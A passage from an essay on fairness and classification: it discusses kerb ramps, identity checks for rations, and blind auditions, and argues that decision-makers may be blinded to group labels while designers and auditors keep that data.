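Even the kerb ramp depended on somebody noticing a need. For decades, city engineers built kerbs without ramps and seem not to have thought of wheelchair users, whom they excluded unintentionally. In the 1940s a disabled veteran pressed the city of Kalamazoo, Michigan, to install some ramps, and around 1970 disabled students and other activists in Berkeley, California, campaigned for many more. The ramps made it harder for blind pedestrians to tell where the pavement ended, because they had used the edge of the kerb as a guide. Cities now put bumpy paving at the bottom of many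 ramps because blind people complained or someone thought to ask them.

A universal service can reach people whom nobody has classified, but only if their needs resemble those of people its designers had in mind. It can also exclude people by checking their identity when they try to use it. The subsidised food shops in Jharkhand served households that were already entitled to rations, but the state then required an identity check that some of them couldn't pass.

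### Who should see, and when

The evidence for and against blind evaluation conflicts less if we distinguish the people making the decision from those who design or audit the procedure. In a blind orchestra audition, the jury deciding who advances doesn't see the player. The people who designed the procedure knew that women were auditioning, which is why they worried that footsteps would reveal a player's sex. The personnel manager kept a list matching numbers to names. Goldin and Rouse, who audited the results decades later, needed those names to follow musicians from one audition to the next and identify which were women.

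A decision-maker may therefore do better without knowing which group each person belongs to, but the designer and the auditor need that information. Without data on candidates' group membership, the French researchers would have learned only that firms interviewed some candidates and not others, and the government might have made anonymous CVs compulsory in the belief that they helped minorities. The bank could likewise have an auditor keep applicants' ethnicity in a separate file. She could then report that the program approves 82 per cent of one group and 11 per cent of the other, and the designers could replace it with another program that also does not use ethnicity.

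This division of labour fails when the decision requires the information. A doctor can't treat a patient fairly without knowing that she needs an interpreter, and a teacher who doesn't know that a pupil is deaf will probably mark him down for not listening. The minority engineer in Dwork's example also does worse if the recruiter can't see her group. In these cases, hiding the label protects people from prejudiced decision-makers but prevents conscientious ones from being fair, and an employer often can't tell in advance which kind it has. It could try both hiding and showing the label, as the French agency did, and compare the results.

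Anonymity is also temporary, since candidates shortlisted without their names still have to be interviewed, and orchestras rarely hold the final round behind a screen. A recruiter who would have rejected a woman's application because of her sex may reject her at the interview instead. The anonymous early rounds still matter, because candidates who are never interviewed have no chance to change a recruiter's mind.

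Keeping personal data away from decision-makers also means relying on whoever holds the data. An employer can ask applicants to state their ethnicity or immigration status on a separate form that goes to an outside auditor and not to the hiring manager. For most applicants, this is a reasonable safeguard against prejudice. For an undocumented cook, it creates another file with his name in it, which is safe only as long as nobody can force the auditor to hand it over.
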